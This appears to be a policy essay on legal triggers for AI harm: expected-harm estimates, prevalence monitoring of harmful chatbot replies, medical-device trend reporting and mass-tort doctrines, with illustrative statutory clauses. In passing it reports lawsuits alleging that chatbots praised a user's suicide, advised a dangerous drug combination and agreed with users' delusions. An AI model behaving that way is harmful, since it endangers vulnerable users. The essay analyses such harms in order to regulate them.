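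A little evidence suggests that reviewers can catch bad inputs. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasoning. The expert objected to all three. But the test involved only one expert, and a company could distort its numbers more subtly.

Outside review is also labor-intensive. Completing one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare mix of skills, and Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method before narrowing them down. An agency would need to specify a short list of scenarios. Otherwise developers could choose the ones with the lowest estimates, and nobody could compare the results.

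### Benefits outside the sum

Besides defense, people use general-purpose models for research, medicine and ordinary work, so a test that counts only harm could restrict a product that does far more good than damage. Koessler and colleagues argued that regulators should weigh benefits when they set the threshold, accepting more risk from more useful technology. They admitted that this is hard. Maritime regulators have estimated benefits from company revenue, but that method would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

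The FRONTIER Act would instead weigh expected benefits in the assessment of each model. For diffuse harm this seems worse, because a developer could offset fraud victims' losses with time saved by other people. Benefits are also at least as easy to exaggerate as harms are to understate. It makes more sense for the legislature to settle that trade-off once, when it sets the threshold, and for each developer to calculate only harm.

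### A sample clause

> *This illustrative clause is not in any bill.* (a) Before releasing a frontier model, and every year afterwards, a large frontier developer shall estimate the harm that the model will add over the next 12 months on each route that the agency lists. (b) For each route, the developer shall multiply yearly attempts, probability of success and harm per success, and subtract the harm expected without generative AI. It shall then add the results for all routes, and also report the total compared with models already available to the public. (c) The developer may subtract harm that defensive use of the model prevents on the same route, if it proves the reduction by the same methods. (d) The developer shall state the total as a 90% range that reflects the uncertainty in every input. Independent assessors chosen by the agency shall review the inputs. (e) The model meets the expected-harm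 threshold if the lower end of the range exceeds $1 billion. (f) If there is more than a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance that one event on any route will kill at least 1,000 people or do at least $100 billion in damage, the developer shall assess that event separately, whatever its expected harm.

The 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster would fall under paragraph (f). Biological weapons would stay off the list in paragraph (a) until evidence supports an estimate, and the existing definition of catastrophic risk would still cover them.

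If Anterola and colleagues are roughly right about low-skill attacks, paragraph (e) could cover every widely used model. That may be acceptable for a modest duty that all large developers can meet. A legislature that wanted to single out unusually dangerous models could apply the $1 billion threshold to the second comparison in paragraph (b), but the total would then exclude most of the small crimes.

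## How would a prevalence trigger work?

A prevalence trigger imposes a duty on a developer based on how common a defined harm or warning sign is in its product. The duty begins when the rate is too high, rises abnormally or represents too many people. The developer can measure this rate, whereas an expected-harm test relies on guesses about how often criminals will attack and how much they will steal. A prevalence trigger suits harms made up of many similar, fairly mild events, such as a chatbot agreeing with its users' delusions.

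### The parts of the trigger

A drafter has to specify six things. The figures in this example are invented, and most of the later calculations use them too.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Defined harm | A reply that encourages a delusion or self-harm |
| Denominator | All conversations in a week |
| Sampling method | 1 million conversations, drawn at random |
| Baseline | 0.07% of conversations, the average over the previous year |
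| Size of change | A rise of at least 20% |
| Response time | Notify the agency within 15 days |

A prevalence trigger should count harmful things the product does. OpenAI's prevalence figures count signs of distress among users, which could become more common just because more unhappy people signed up. Counting harmful replies avoids that problem, but someone has to judge which replies are harmful, and clinicians don't always agree.

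The choice of denominator can greatly change the result. Suppose 10,000 of the million conversations involve a user in crisis, and 700 of those contain a harmful reply. That is 0.07% of all conversations, or 7% of crisis conversations. If a recession doubled the number of users in crisis, the first figure would double to 0.14%, while the second would stay at 7%. The share of crisis conversations better measures the product, and the share of all conversations better measures the burden on the public. A rate per message is probably the worst choice, because a developer could halve it by making the chatbot send twice as many harmless messages.

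The sample has to be drawn from everyone who uses the product. If it left out free accounts, a developer could try a risky feature on free users without affecting the measured rate.

A new product has no past rate, so its baseline has to come from the developer's previous model, similar products or a figure the agency sets. The previous model's rate is the easiest to use, but if that model was unusually harmful, its successor could be just as harmful without setting off the trigger.

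Response time depends on how often the rate is measured, how soon it is reported and how long the developer has to bring it down. Weekly measurements are of little use to an agency that receives them once a year.

### A rate, a rise or a number of people

The law could set the trigger at a fixed rate, an abnormal rise above the baseline, or a number of people affected. The same product can meet the trigger under one of these designs but not under another.

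Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 0.1% of them, or 100,000 people, receive a harmful reply in a year. The next year, the developer halves the rate to 0.05%, but the number of users triples to 300 million. The number of people harmed rises by half, to 150,000.

| Design | Threshold | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 0.08% of users | Met | Not met |
| Abnormal rise | 20% above the previous year's rate | Nothing to compare | Not met |
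| People affected | 120,000 | Not met | Met |

The fixed rate would release the developer from its duties in the year more people were harmed, while the count would impose duties in the year the product became twice as safe for each user. The count could also mislead if the 200 million new users had left a more dangerous competitor, because harm across the whole market might have fallen.

An abnormal rise is the best of the three for catching a faulty update. The current rate is compared with the developer's own earlier rate, so nobody has to decide how much harm is acceptable. A fixed rate requires that decision, and for psychological harm there is little evidence to base it on. But a law triggered only by rises would never apply to a product whose rate of harm was high from the start and stayed level.

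### Harm that never starts or stops

Gomez and colleagues proposed monitoring of this kind after finding that rules written for incidents could not handle standing conditions. If the mere presence of a continuous harm meets the threshold, the alarm is on permanently and tells officials nothing. If the threshold requires a distinct event, the alarm never sounds. They argued that the useful signal is an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution. They called this tolerance-based monitoring and set out three steps:

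1. Agree on categories of harm, so that different developers' figures are comparable.
2. Measure continuously. What companies have published so far are one-off research snapshots.
3. Set tolerances. A developer would have to report a spike above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, or a rate that crosses a threshold for a particular harm.

The order matters because without agreed categories and continuous data, each developer in effect sets its own baseline. Banks, for example, could monitor their operational losses against tolerances only after the international Basel II rules gave them common categories. Gomez and colleagues also warned that there are too few recorded AI incidents to establish reliable baselines. Developers have far more data in their conversation logs, but they would probably need to pool it.

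They did not try the proposal on real prevalence data.

### Fraud rates and outage limits in finance

Gomez and colleagues pointed to two financial precedents, fraud-loss baselines and the Bank of England's impact tolerances, without examining how well either performs.

The EU's 2018 technical standards on payment security contain a fixed-rate trigger for fraud. A bank may skip the extra identity check on a low-risk online card payment of up to €100 only if fraud makes up no more than 0.13% of the value of such payments over a rolling quarter. The limit is 0.06% for payments of up to €250 and 0.01% for those of up to €500. A bank that exceeds a limit must tell its regulator immediately, and it loses the exemption if it stays above the limit for two quarters in a row.

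An AI law could copy how these limits tighten as the stakes rise and how banks know in advance what they will lose by exceeding them. The measurement would be harder to copy, because customers usually complain to their bank when money disappears, whereas people misled by a chatbot may not know it and, if they do, have little reason to tell the developer.

The Bank of England requires banks and insurers to set impact tolerances, which define the point at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. A bank might decide, for example, that its customers can't go more than a day without being able to make payments. Impact tolerances are a poor model for measuring how common a harm is, because an outage has a clear beginning and end, but they are a good model for response time. A law could similarly require a developer to state in advance how many days a raised rate of harmful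 replies may continue before the developer withdraws the update responsible.

### Trend reporting for medical devices

The closest working model is Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which governs medical devices. Manufacturers must report any statistically significant increase (one too large to be a plausible result of chance) in the frequency or severity of minor incidents or expected side effects. The duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and has led, or could lead, to risks that the benefits don't justify. Britain has a similar duty to report adverse trends, according to *Vigilance reporting requirements* from the MHRA, its medicines and devices regulator.

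Most of the practical detail is in draft guidance from a group representing the EU's member states, MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025). One of its examples is an adhesive patch that starts to cause more skin rashes than the manufacturer predicted. No rash is a serious incident, but a large enough increase could mean that the patch does more harm than good. The process runs as follows:

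1. Before any problem appears, the manufacturer writes down the expected frequency, the threshold, the statistical method and the observation period.
2. It collects reports from all over the world, because data from Europe alone may be too sparse to show a trend.
3. When a threshold is passed, it investigates the likely cause and whether the risk is acceptable, and only then sends its first report.
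4. It corrects the problem. The correction can count as effective when the number of events falls below the threshold and no new countries are affected.

National authorities can make their own assessment and order further measures. The draft also recommends including data on older devices with a similar design. A similar rule would be sensible for successive versions of an AI model.

Two features would be risky in an AI law. Article 88 sets no deadline for reporting, so a manufacturer can spend a long time on its preliminary analysis. Manufacturers also set the thresholds themselves. Separate EU guidance from MDCG, quoted in RAPS's *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations*, leaves it "up to the manufacturer" to choose suitable methods, parameters and values. This may work when a company can use clinical studies to predict how many patients will get a rash. An AI developer has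 nothing comparable for emotional dependence, so it would have much more freedom to choose a convenient threshold.

There is little evidence on how well trend reporting works, and much of it comes from the industry. The lobby group MedTech Europe (2025) complained that manufacturers and authorities struggle to find examples of a trend that creates an unacceptable risk without involving serious incidents, which companies must report anyway. It wanted trend data to go into periodic safety reports instead. Yet the same document proposed moving "low value" events, which companies now report one by one and which some manufacturers say make up as much as half of their incident reports, into trend reporting. The group therefore seems to object more to a separate, overlapping report than to monitoring trends.

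The overlap would probably be smaller for chatbots. When a device seriously injures a patient, someone can describe the incident, but a user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never have a specific incident to report.

MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR simplification proposal provides a more proportionate approach to life cycle oversight* (2026) added that reports of serious incidents had risen by over 20% while corrective actions rose by only 1%, figures it attributed to the European Commission. It inferred that more reporting had not made devices safer. The figures are reason to worry that reports can accumulate without much effect, but they don't concern trend reports or show how many of the additional incidents needed correction.

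The European Commission's 2025 evaluation of the device rules found that the EU's central database would remain incomplete until its use became mandatory, and that there was limited evidence on the impact of the transparency measures. That December, the Commission proposed simplifying the rules. Its summary of the proposal listed less frequent safety reports and a longer deadline for reporting some serious incidents, but no change to Article 88.

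### When should the alarm sound?

In the running example, the baseline is 0.07%, so a sample of 1 million conversations should contain about 700 harmful ones. The count will vary by chance from one sample to the next. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, which for rare events is roughly the square root of the expected number. Here that is about 26.5. A common rule is to sound the alarm at three standard deviations above the expected number:

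alarm level = 700 + 3 × 26.5 ≈ 779

If nothing has changed, only about 1 sample in 700 will exceed this level. But a developer that checked 20 harms every week would make 1,040 checks a year and have one or two false alarms.

The rise needed to set off the alarm depends heavily on the size of the sample:

| Conversations sampled | Harmful ones expected | Alarm sounds at about | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
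| 10,000 | 7 | 15 | 113% |
| 100,000 | 70 | 95 | 36% |
| 1 million | 700 | 779 | 11% |
| 100 million | 70,000 | 70,794 | 1.1% |

The rate of harm could double without activating the trigger if the sample were the smallest one, whereas the largest sample would activate it for a rise from 0.07% to 0.071%, a change that is almost certainly real but hardly matters. The law therefore needs a minimum size of change as well as a test for whether the change is due to chance, much as Article 88 requires an increase to affect the balance of benefits and risks.

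With a 20% minimum, the alarm in the million-conversation sample would sound at a count of 840. If the true rate had risen by exactly 20%, the count would pass 840 only about half the time. If it had risen by 30%, the alarm would sound about 99% of the time. A legislature that wants to catch most 20% rises has to set the minimum below 20%.

These calculations assume that someone can identify harmful conversations perfectly. The detector described earlier would add about 10,000 false alarms, and random variation in that number would hide real changes. A trigger based on the raw number of flags would fire only after the true number of harmful conversations had risen by about 49%. Auditors could detect smaller rises by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations, but they would have to read about 3,600 to detect a 20% rise.

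A prevalence trigger can also miss slow growth. If the rate rose by 8% every quarter and the law compared each quarter only with the one before, the increase would never reach the 20% minimum, even though the rate would be two and a half times as high after three years. Comparing each result with a fixed reference year as well would solve this.

A rise confined to one group can also go unnoticed. Suppose teenagers make up 5% of conversations and their rate triples while everyone else's stays the same. The overall rate rises by only 10%, to 770 per million, which is below even the alarm level of 779. Gomez and colleagues noted that developers already use age prediction and indicators of mental-health risk, so measuring vulnerable groups separately should be feasible. Each group would need a large enough sample of its own.

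### Would developers look less hard?

A developer that finds fewer harmful conversations is less likely to reach the threshold. Suppose two chatbots both have 700 harmful conversations per million. One developer's detector finds 90% of them, or 630, and the other's finds 45%, or 315, so the chatbot with the worse detector would appear safer.

Auditors could correct for the harmful conversations a detector misses by planting test conversations they know to be harmful and counting how many it finds. After human reviewers removed the false alarms, auditors would divide the number of real harmful conversations found by the share of tests caught. A detector that found 630 conversations and caught 90% of the tests would give an estimate of 700, as would one that found 315 and caught 45%. The test conversations would have to resemble real ones, or a developer could build a detector that is good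 at finding only the tests.

Developers could also lower the count by redefining the harm. An agency can prevent most of this by writing the definitions itself, but definitions and detectors will sometimes need to change. When they do, the developer should run the old and new methods on the same samples for a few months. If the old method finds 700 cases and the new one finds 500, the baseline should become 500, and the developer should get no credit for the 29% drop.

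A trigger based on a rise gives developers a less obvious incentive to start with a high baseline. If a developer overcounted at first, reporting 1,000 cases per million when the true rate was 700, a 20% rise would mean 1,200. Even if later counts were accurate, the true rate could grow by 71% before meeting the trigger. Outside auditors therefore need to be involved from the first measurement. If the baseline falls whenever a developer makes its product safer, the developer is more likely to meet the trigger later, but if the baseline never falls, much of the improvement can be lost without meeting it. Adjusting the baseline once a year seems a reasonable compromise.

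Developers might also lower the measured rate of harm by ending conversations with anyone who seems distressed, which could leave some of those people worse off. An auditor should at least report how often the product ends conversations this way.

Penalties also affect the incentive to measure. Gomez and colleagues mention that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. An AI law could similarly provide that reporting a rise in prevalence is not an admission of fault, while treating a refusal to measure as if the threshold had been passed. Some incentive not to measure would remain, but refusing would no longer be the safest option.

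### The cost in privacy

A prevalence trigger requires someone or something to examine what users write to chatbots, and people tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor. Users who know their messages are examined may say less. That would be a harm in itself, and it would also lower the measured rate even if the underlying problem were just as common.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already do this, but a legal duty would extend the practice to companies that have chosen not to, including services that promise not to keep conversations. In the United States, the duty could also raise constitutional questions, because a company that searches private messages on the government's orders may count as the government's agent.

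Measuring a rate intrudes on privacy far less than finding individual users does. Suppose people have 1 billion conversations with a chatbot each week. Software checks a random million of them, and auditors read 3,600 of those it flags. The chance that a person will read any particular conversation is about 1 in 280,000. That chance rises to about 1 in 3,300 if the conversation contains a harmful reply, so the people the law is meant to protect are the most likely to have their conversations read.

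Safeguards can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy. Auditors could work on the developer's systems with names removed from the conversations, take away only totals, and delete their copies soon afterwards. The law could forbid anyone to use the sample to identify users or report them to the police. Researchers could also avoid reading private conversations by posing as users in crisis and counting the harmful replies. That would show how the product behaves in a given situation but not how often the situation arises, so it could replace only part of the sampling.

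The loss of privacy is easier to justify for severe harms, such as encouragement of suicide, than for vaguely defined ones, so a legislature should keep the list of harms short.

### A sample clause

> *This illustrative clause is not in any bill.* (a) The agency shall define each listed harm and the method of measuring it. (b) Every quarter, an independent auditor shall estimate the prevalence of each listed harm in a random sample of a large frontier developer's conversations, for all users and separately for users under 18. The auditor shall correct the estimates for detection errors. (c) The developer shall notify the agency within 15 days if prevalence in either group (i) exceeds a ceiling set by the agency, or (ii) is at least 20% above the average for the previous 12 months or for a fixed reference year, and the increase is statistically significant. (d) The developer shall also notify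 the agency if a listed harm has affected more than 120,000 people in any 12-month period. (e) A developer that changes its detection method shall run the old and new methods on the same samples for at least one quarter. (f) If a developer prevents measurement, the agency may treat the thresholds as exceeded. (g) Nobody may use a sample to identify a user, and the auditor shall delete each sample within 30 days of completing the estimate.

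The chatbot that halved its rate while tripling its users would fall under paragraph (d) because it would have harmed 150,000 people. The rate that grew by 8% a quarter would be 26% above its reference-year level by the third quarter, so paragraph (c) would apply.

Paragraph (d) is the most intrusive part. To count people rather than conversations, the developer would have to link each user's conversations over a year, for instance by using a code in place of a name. A legislature that found this unacceptable could drop the paragraph and rely on the ceiling and the 20% rise, but then a popular product could harm more people every year without reaching any threshold.

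## What can mass-tort law lend to a statute?

A mass tort is a large set of similar injuries that people blame on the same product or conduct, such as asbestos, a drug or an addictive app. Courts in these cases face much the same difficulty as a legislature writing an aggregate test. The injuries happen in different places over many years, most could have other causes, and no single event connects them. Judges and scholars have developed several tools for such cases, and a statute could borrow some of them.

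### Coordinated suits and test trials

In a class action, one case decides the claims of everyone in the class. That rarely works for personal injuries, because the victims' histories differ too much. Courts instead send the separate suits to one judge, who handles the questions and evidence they share. Lawyers or the judge then pick a few suits for test trials. A verdict binds only the parties to that trial, but it helps both sides estimate what the other claims are worth. Most of those claims then settle.

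The suits against OpenAI are near the start of this process. Seven suits filed in November 2025 raised the possibility of a chatbot mass tort, according to Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits alleging that ChatGPT had caused mental health problems and pushed some users to suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), though National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers the suit over the death of the teenager Adam Raine. The suits all allege that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT, was defective, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, a group that brings such suits.

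By August, the judge had got no further than approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, and EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit filed on 4 November alleging that Google's Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

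The social media cases are further along. In thousands of suits, plaintiffs allege that Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube designed their apps to be addictive. The first test trial ended in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

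There has been no second verdict in Los Angeles. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims. The trial after that concerned two more, known as S.J. and K.D.B. Meta settled with S.J. and then, shortly afterwards, with K.D.B., two days after jury selection began. Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled with both on 2 November (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)).

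Meta's largest payment came from suits by state attorneys general, which it agreed in August to settle by paying nearly every state a total of up to $18 billion over harm to teenagers, according to Claims Journal. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure at the time. The settlement is up to 3,000 times the one Los Angeles verdict. The two sums cover different claims, so the ratio means little in itself, but it suggests that a defendant feels much more pressure when someone sues over the total harm.

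### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by its defective product, even if nobody can prove the manufacturer was careless. These rules developed around physical goods, and AI companies argue that they don't fit software. Google has argued that a chatbot's outputs are too dynamic for product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

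The leading ruling so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), went against the industry. The mother of a boy who had killed himself sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots. As Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explained, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim that the design was defective and rejected the argument that software can never be a product. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. That distinction will be hard to apply to a chatbot, since a tendency to agree with delusions could count as either design or expression.

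The judge in *Garcia* also rejected a free-speech defence "at least for now", according to The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025). The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle, so neither a jury nor an appeals court has tested the ruling. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* predicts that the First Amendment will be the next point of dispute.

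A statute can avoid the question of whether AI models are products by naming the systems it covers. The question arises again if a legislature extends an existing product law to AI without saying that they are.

### Two questions about cause

Courts in mass-tort cases distinguish general causation, whether the product can cause this kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it caused this person's harm. For example, asbestos and smoking can both cause lung cancer, so a smoker who worked with asbestos may prove general causation but fail to prove specific causation.

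In most mass torts, the evidence for general causation is better than the evidence for specific causation. Researchers can compare thousands of exposed workers with thousands of others, but a single tumour usually carries no sign of what caused it. Chatbot cases are close to the reverse. The law journal post *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts that Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT it was time to end his life, and it answered with praise and a farewell. A jury can read that exchange, and although it does not prove that Shamblin would otherwise have lived, few victims of a toxic chemical have evidence as direct. Law360 described a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose, allegedly after ChatGPT advised him to combine certain drugs. If the messages show the advice and a toxicology report shows those drugs, specific causation may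 be fairly easy to prove.

General causation for psychological harm is much less certain, because nobody has shown how much chatbots change the suicide rate, or in which direction.

A court has to decide who gets paid, so it needs to know which injuries the defendant caused. A statute that only requires a developer to report or investigate could apply without that information. It could take effect once there is good evidence that a model causes, say, more than 50 extra deaths a year, even if nobody can tell which deaths those are. This distinction is probably the most useful idea in mass-tort law for drafting an aggregate test.

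### When the risk has to double

A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Some courts turn this into a statistical test. They start from the relative risk, which is the rate of the harm among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed:

probability that the exposure caused one case = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

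The probability passes 50% only when the product more than doubles the risk (a relative risk above 2). A federal appeals court used this rule in 1995 to reject claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects (*Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, on its return from the Supreme Court). Other courts treat a doubling as a guide, because evidence about a particular plaintiff can raise or lower the probability. The formula can also mislead when an exposure brings forward harm that would have happened later anyway.

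In the earlier example, a model has 100 million users, and 60 more of them die each year than would without it. If these deaths are suicides, and 14,000 users a year would have killed themselves anyway, the relative risk is 14,060 ÷ 14,000, or about 1.004, and the probability that the model caused any given death is about 0.4%. Although the model caused 60 deaths, no family could win on statistics alone.

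The doubling-of-risk rule would be a poor trigger for a statute, because a model could cause nearly 14,000 extra deaths a year without doubling the risk.

Even without the rule, 60 extra deaths would not be detectable. The yearly number of suicides would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 118, so an increase of 60 would not stand out even if the baseline were perfect. An alarm set at three standard deviations would require about 355 extra deaths. If the baseline were off by 1%, the error would be 140 deaths, more than twice the effect. Population evidence works well for detecting a large increase in a rare harm, but not a small increase in a common one.

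### Paying in proportion to probability

The law professor David Rosenberg proposed a different rule in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984). The defendant would pay every victim a share of their damages equal to the probability that it caused the harm, whether that was 5% or 95%. Here is how the two rules compare for the same 100 million users:

| Deaths a year with the model | Deaths the model caused | Probability for each death | Deaths paid for if risk must double | Deaths paid for in proportion |
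|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,060 | 60 | 0.4% | 0 | 60 |
| 21,000 | 7,000 | 33% | 0 | 7,000 |
| 29,400 | 15,400 | 52% | 29,400 | 15,400 |

The last column always matches the second, so the developer pays for exactly the harm it caused. The doubling rule makes it pay either nothing or nearly twice that amount.

This has a drawback as a way to compensate families. If damages for each death were $5 million, each of the 14,060 families in the first row would receive about $21,000, and nearly all the money would go to families whose loss the model did not cause. Courts have mostly kept the traditional standard of proof, although many accept a similar idea when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival.

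A statute could count deaths toward a threshold by multiplying the number of cases by the probability of causation in each, without adopting the payments. The result is the excess over the baseline, which the expected-harm test also measures, except that here the deaths have already happened. A legislature could set the share of causation this way for harms where individual cases look alike, and use case-by-case evidence where it exists, as it does for many frauds.

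### When nobody knows whose product it was

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed tumours because her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and decades later she couldn't show which one had made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its own share unless it could prove that it hadn't made those pills. Some states adopted versions of this rule, while others, including Illinois, rejected it.

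A drafter might hope to use market share to divide up fraud losses that nobody can trace to a model, such as the $893 million in AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI. But *Sindell* depended on the pills being interchangeable. Models aren't, because some refuse far more criminal requests than others. Suppose that three developers share the market, and that auditors pose as swindlers and record how often each model helps. The last column weights each developer's market share by how often its model helped:

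| Developer | Market share | How often its model helps | Loss by market share | Loss by share and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | $536 million | $167 million |
| B | 30% | 2% | $268 million | $167 million |
| C | 10% | 20% | $89 million | $558 million |

Plain market share gives A the largest part of the loss, even though A did the most to prevent it, and gives C the smallest. The weighted version is much fairer. It probably still gives C too small a share, because criminals would move to the model that helps them. It also doesn't work for downloadable models, since nobody knows how much anyone uses them.

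Market-share liability addresses cases where one of several companies caused the harm and no one can tell which, so it doesn't help with a fraud to which several developers' models all contributed. A regulator could reasonably use the weighted shares to decide which developers to investigate first. They are too rough for a threshold that triggers heavy duties, because the three market shares and the audit results would all be disputed.

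### Public nuisance and opioids

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the right to clean river water. Usually a government sues, and the court can order the defendant to stop the interference or to pay for reducing it.

States, cities and counties used public nuisance law against companies that made, distributed and dispensed opioid painkillers. They could argue that the companies had together helped create a continuing crisis, without having to prove which company's pills had caused which overdose. The companies agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion in total. In 2022, after a trial, a federal judge found that the pharmacy chain Walgreens had contributed to a public nuisance in San Francisco by filling suspicious prescriptions without proper checks.

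Other courts rejected public nuisance claims over opioids. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson and held that public nuisance law did not extend to making and selling a lawful product. It feared that companies could otherwise be liable for almost any social problem connected with their products. In 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute ruled out such claims, which removed the basis for a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains. Most of the opioid money came from settlements, so it is weak evidence that the legal theory is sound.

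Still, public nuisance fits a standing condition better than any other mass-tort doctrine, because a nuisance is a continuing condition and the remedy is to reduce it from now on. A steady flow of scam messages is more like river pollution than a series of accidents.

A legislature can also address the Oklahoma court's concern by defining the nuisance in advance. New York did this for guns in 2021, with a statute that treats certain dangerous sales and marketing practices as a public nuisance. An AI statute could use the prevalence trigger to set a numeric threshold, which ordinary nuisance law lacks. It could declare a harmful reply rate above that threshold a public nuisance and let a court order the developer to lower the rate.

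### Three lawsuits in two years

US product safety law already has a trigger that counts lawsuits. Section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which Congress added in 1990, works like this:

1. People sue over death or "grievous bodily injury" from a particular model of a consumer product. Such injuries include amputations, severe burns and the loss of important bodily functions.
2. At least three of the suits end in a settlement by the manufacturer or a judgment for the plaintiff within the same two-year period.
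3. The manufacturer has 30 days after the third to report the suits to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency. Any further ones in that period need reports too.

The manufacturer doesn't have to say how much it paid, and may deny that its product caused the injury. The agency generally can't publish the report.

This rule is well drafted because it doesn't require a baseline, a sample or a relative risk, since the manufacturer knows which cases it has settled. The duty is light enough that three cases can justify it without proof of a pattern. The two-year periods are less sensible because they are fixed instead of rolling. The current one ends on 31 December 2026.

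The social media cases give a rough idea of how an AI version might perform. If the law covered psychiatric injury, the March verdict and the settlements with S.J. and K.D.B. would have brought Meta's count to three by 30 October 2026, and possibly earlier. But K.D.B. is 18 and says she began using the platforms other than YouTube at around the age of nine, so the law would have been triggered about nine years after she started using them.

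AI products change much faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, two weeks after the court coordinated the suits about it. A trigger that required three results about that "particular model" might produce its first report long after people had stopped using the model. The trigger should therefore count results about all versions of a product together.

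Most of the delay comes from waiting for cases to end. Counting every suit when it is filed would be quickest, but anyone can file a weak complaint. A reasonable compromise is to count a suit once it survives the defendant's first motion to dismiss, or once the defendant pays to settle it. The *Garcia* suit survived that motion about seven months after it was filed.

The law also has to define what counts as one case. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court and his estate sued in federal court, where a judge has let the suit proceed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The event involved two deaths and led to two suits, but it should count as one case because the purpose of counting is to find a pattern.

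> *This illustrative clause is not in any bill.* (a) A large frontier developer shall notify the agency within 30 days after three qualifying claims concern the same product, in any version, within any 24-month period. (b) A claim qualifies if it alleges death, serious physical injury or a diagnosed psychiatric injury, and has either survived a motion to dismiss or ended in a payment to the claimant. (c) Claims in court and in arbitration both count. Claims that arise from one event count as one. (d) The notice shall describe each alleged injury and the developer's response. The notice is not an admission of fault. (e) The agency may publish the number of claims and the kinds of injury, but not any claimant's name.

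Three claims against a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users are enough to justify a notice, but far too few to justify restricting the model. The trigger would also miss most fraud, because victims who don't know which model wrote the messages can't tell whom to sue. It works best for deaths and severe injuries among a developer's own users, where families can find the conversations. Even there, it should run alongside a prevalence trigger, which can give a warning before anyone brings a claim.

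### Three bills about liability

Some proposals would use a harm threshold to decide who can sue. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published two model bills in July 2026 for states to adopt. An Illinois bill would have protected developers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, comes closest to an aggregate test. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for "catastrophic harm". Harm qualifies if one event, or the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over any 12 months, causes 100 deaths or substantial physical injury or illness to 500 people. Property damage qualifies if it totals more than $1 billion over 12 months, and disruption of critical infrastructure qualifies with no numerical threshold.

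The bill has a rolling window and groups harm by developer, two features missing from the frontier laws. It has no list of dangerous conduct and does not require a common root cause. The sixty suicides would not meet the threshold, but 120 in a year would if the plaintiffs could prove that the developer's models caused at least 100 of them. Psychological injury would not count unless it led to death or physical illness. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), refers to "serious injury", which makes the coverage sound wider than it is.

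Fraud is harder to classify because the text does not specify whether money lost to it is "damage to property". The text also does not specify whether property damage is added up across all of one developer's models, as deaths are.

The bill's biggest problem is that it would be hard to use. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness or a defect, but the harm must still be "caused by" a model. A family suing over one death would also have to prove the cause of at least 99 others. A class action or the state attorney general could do this more easily, perhaps using population-level evidence, although the bill does not say whether such evidence is enough. Until the hundredth death, the family could not sue under the bill and would have to rely on ordinary law, which the bill preserves.

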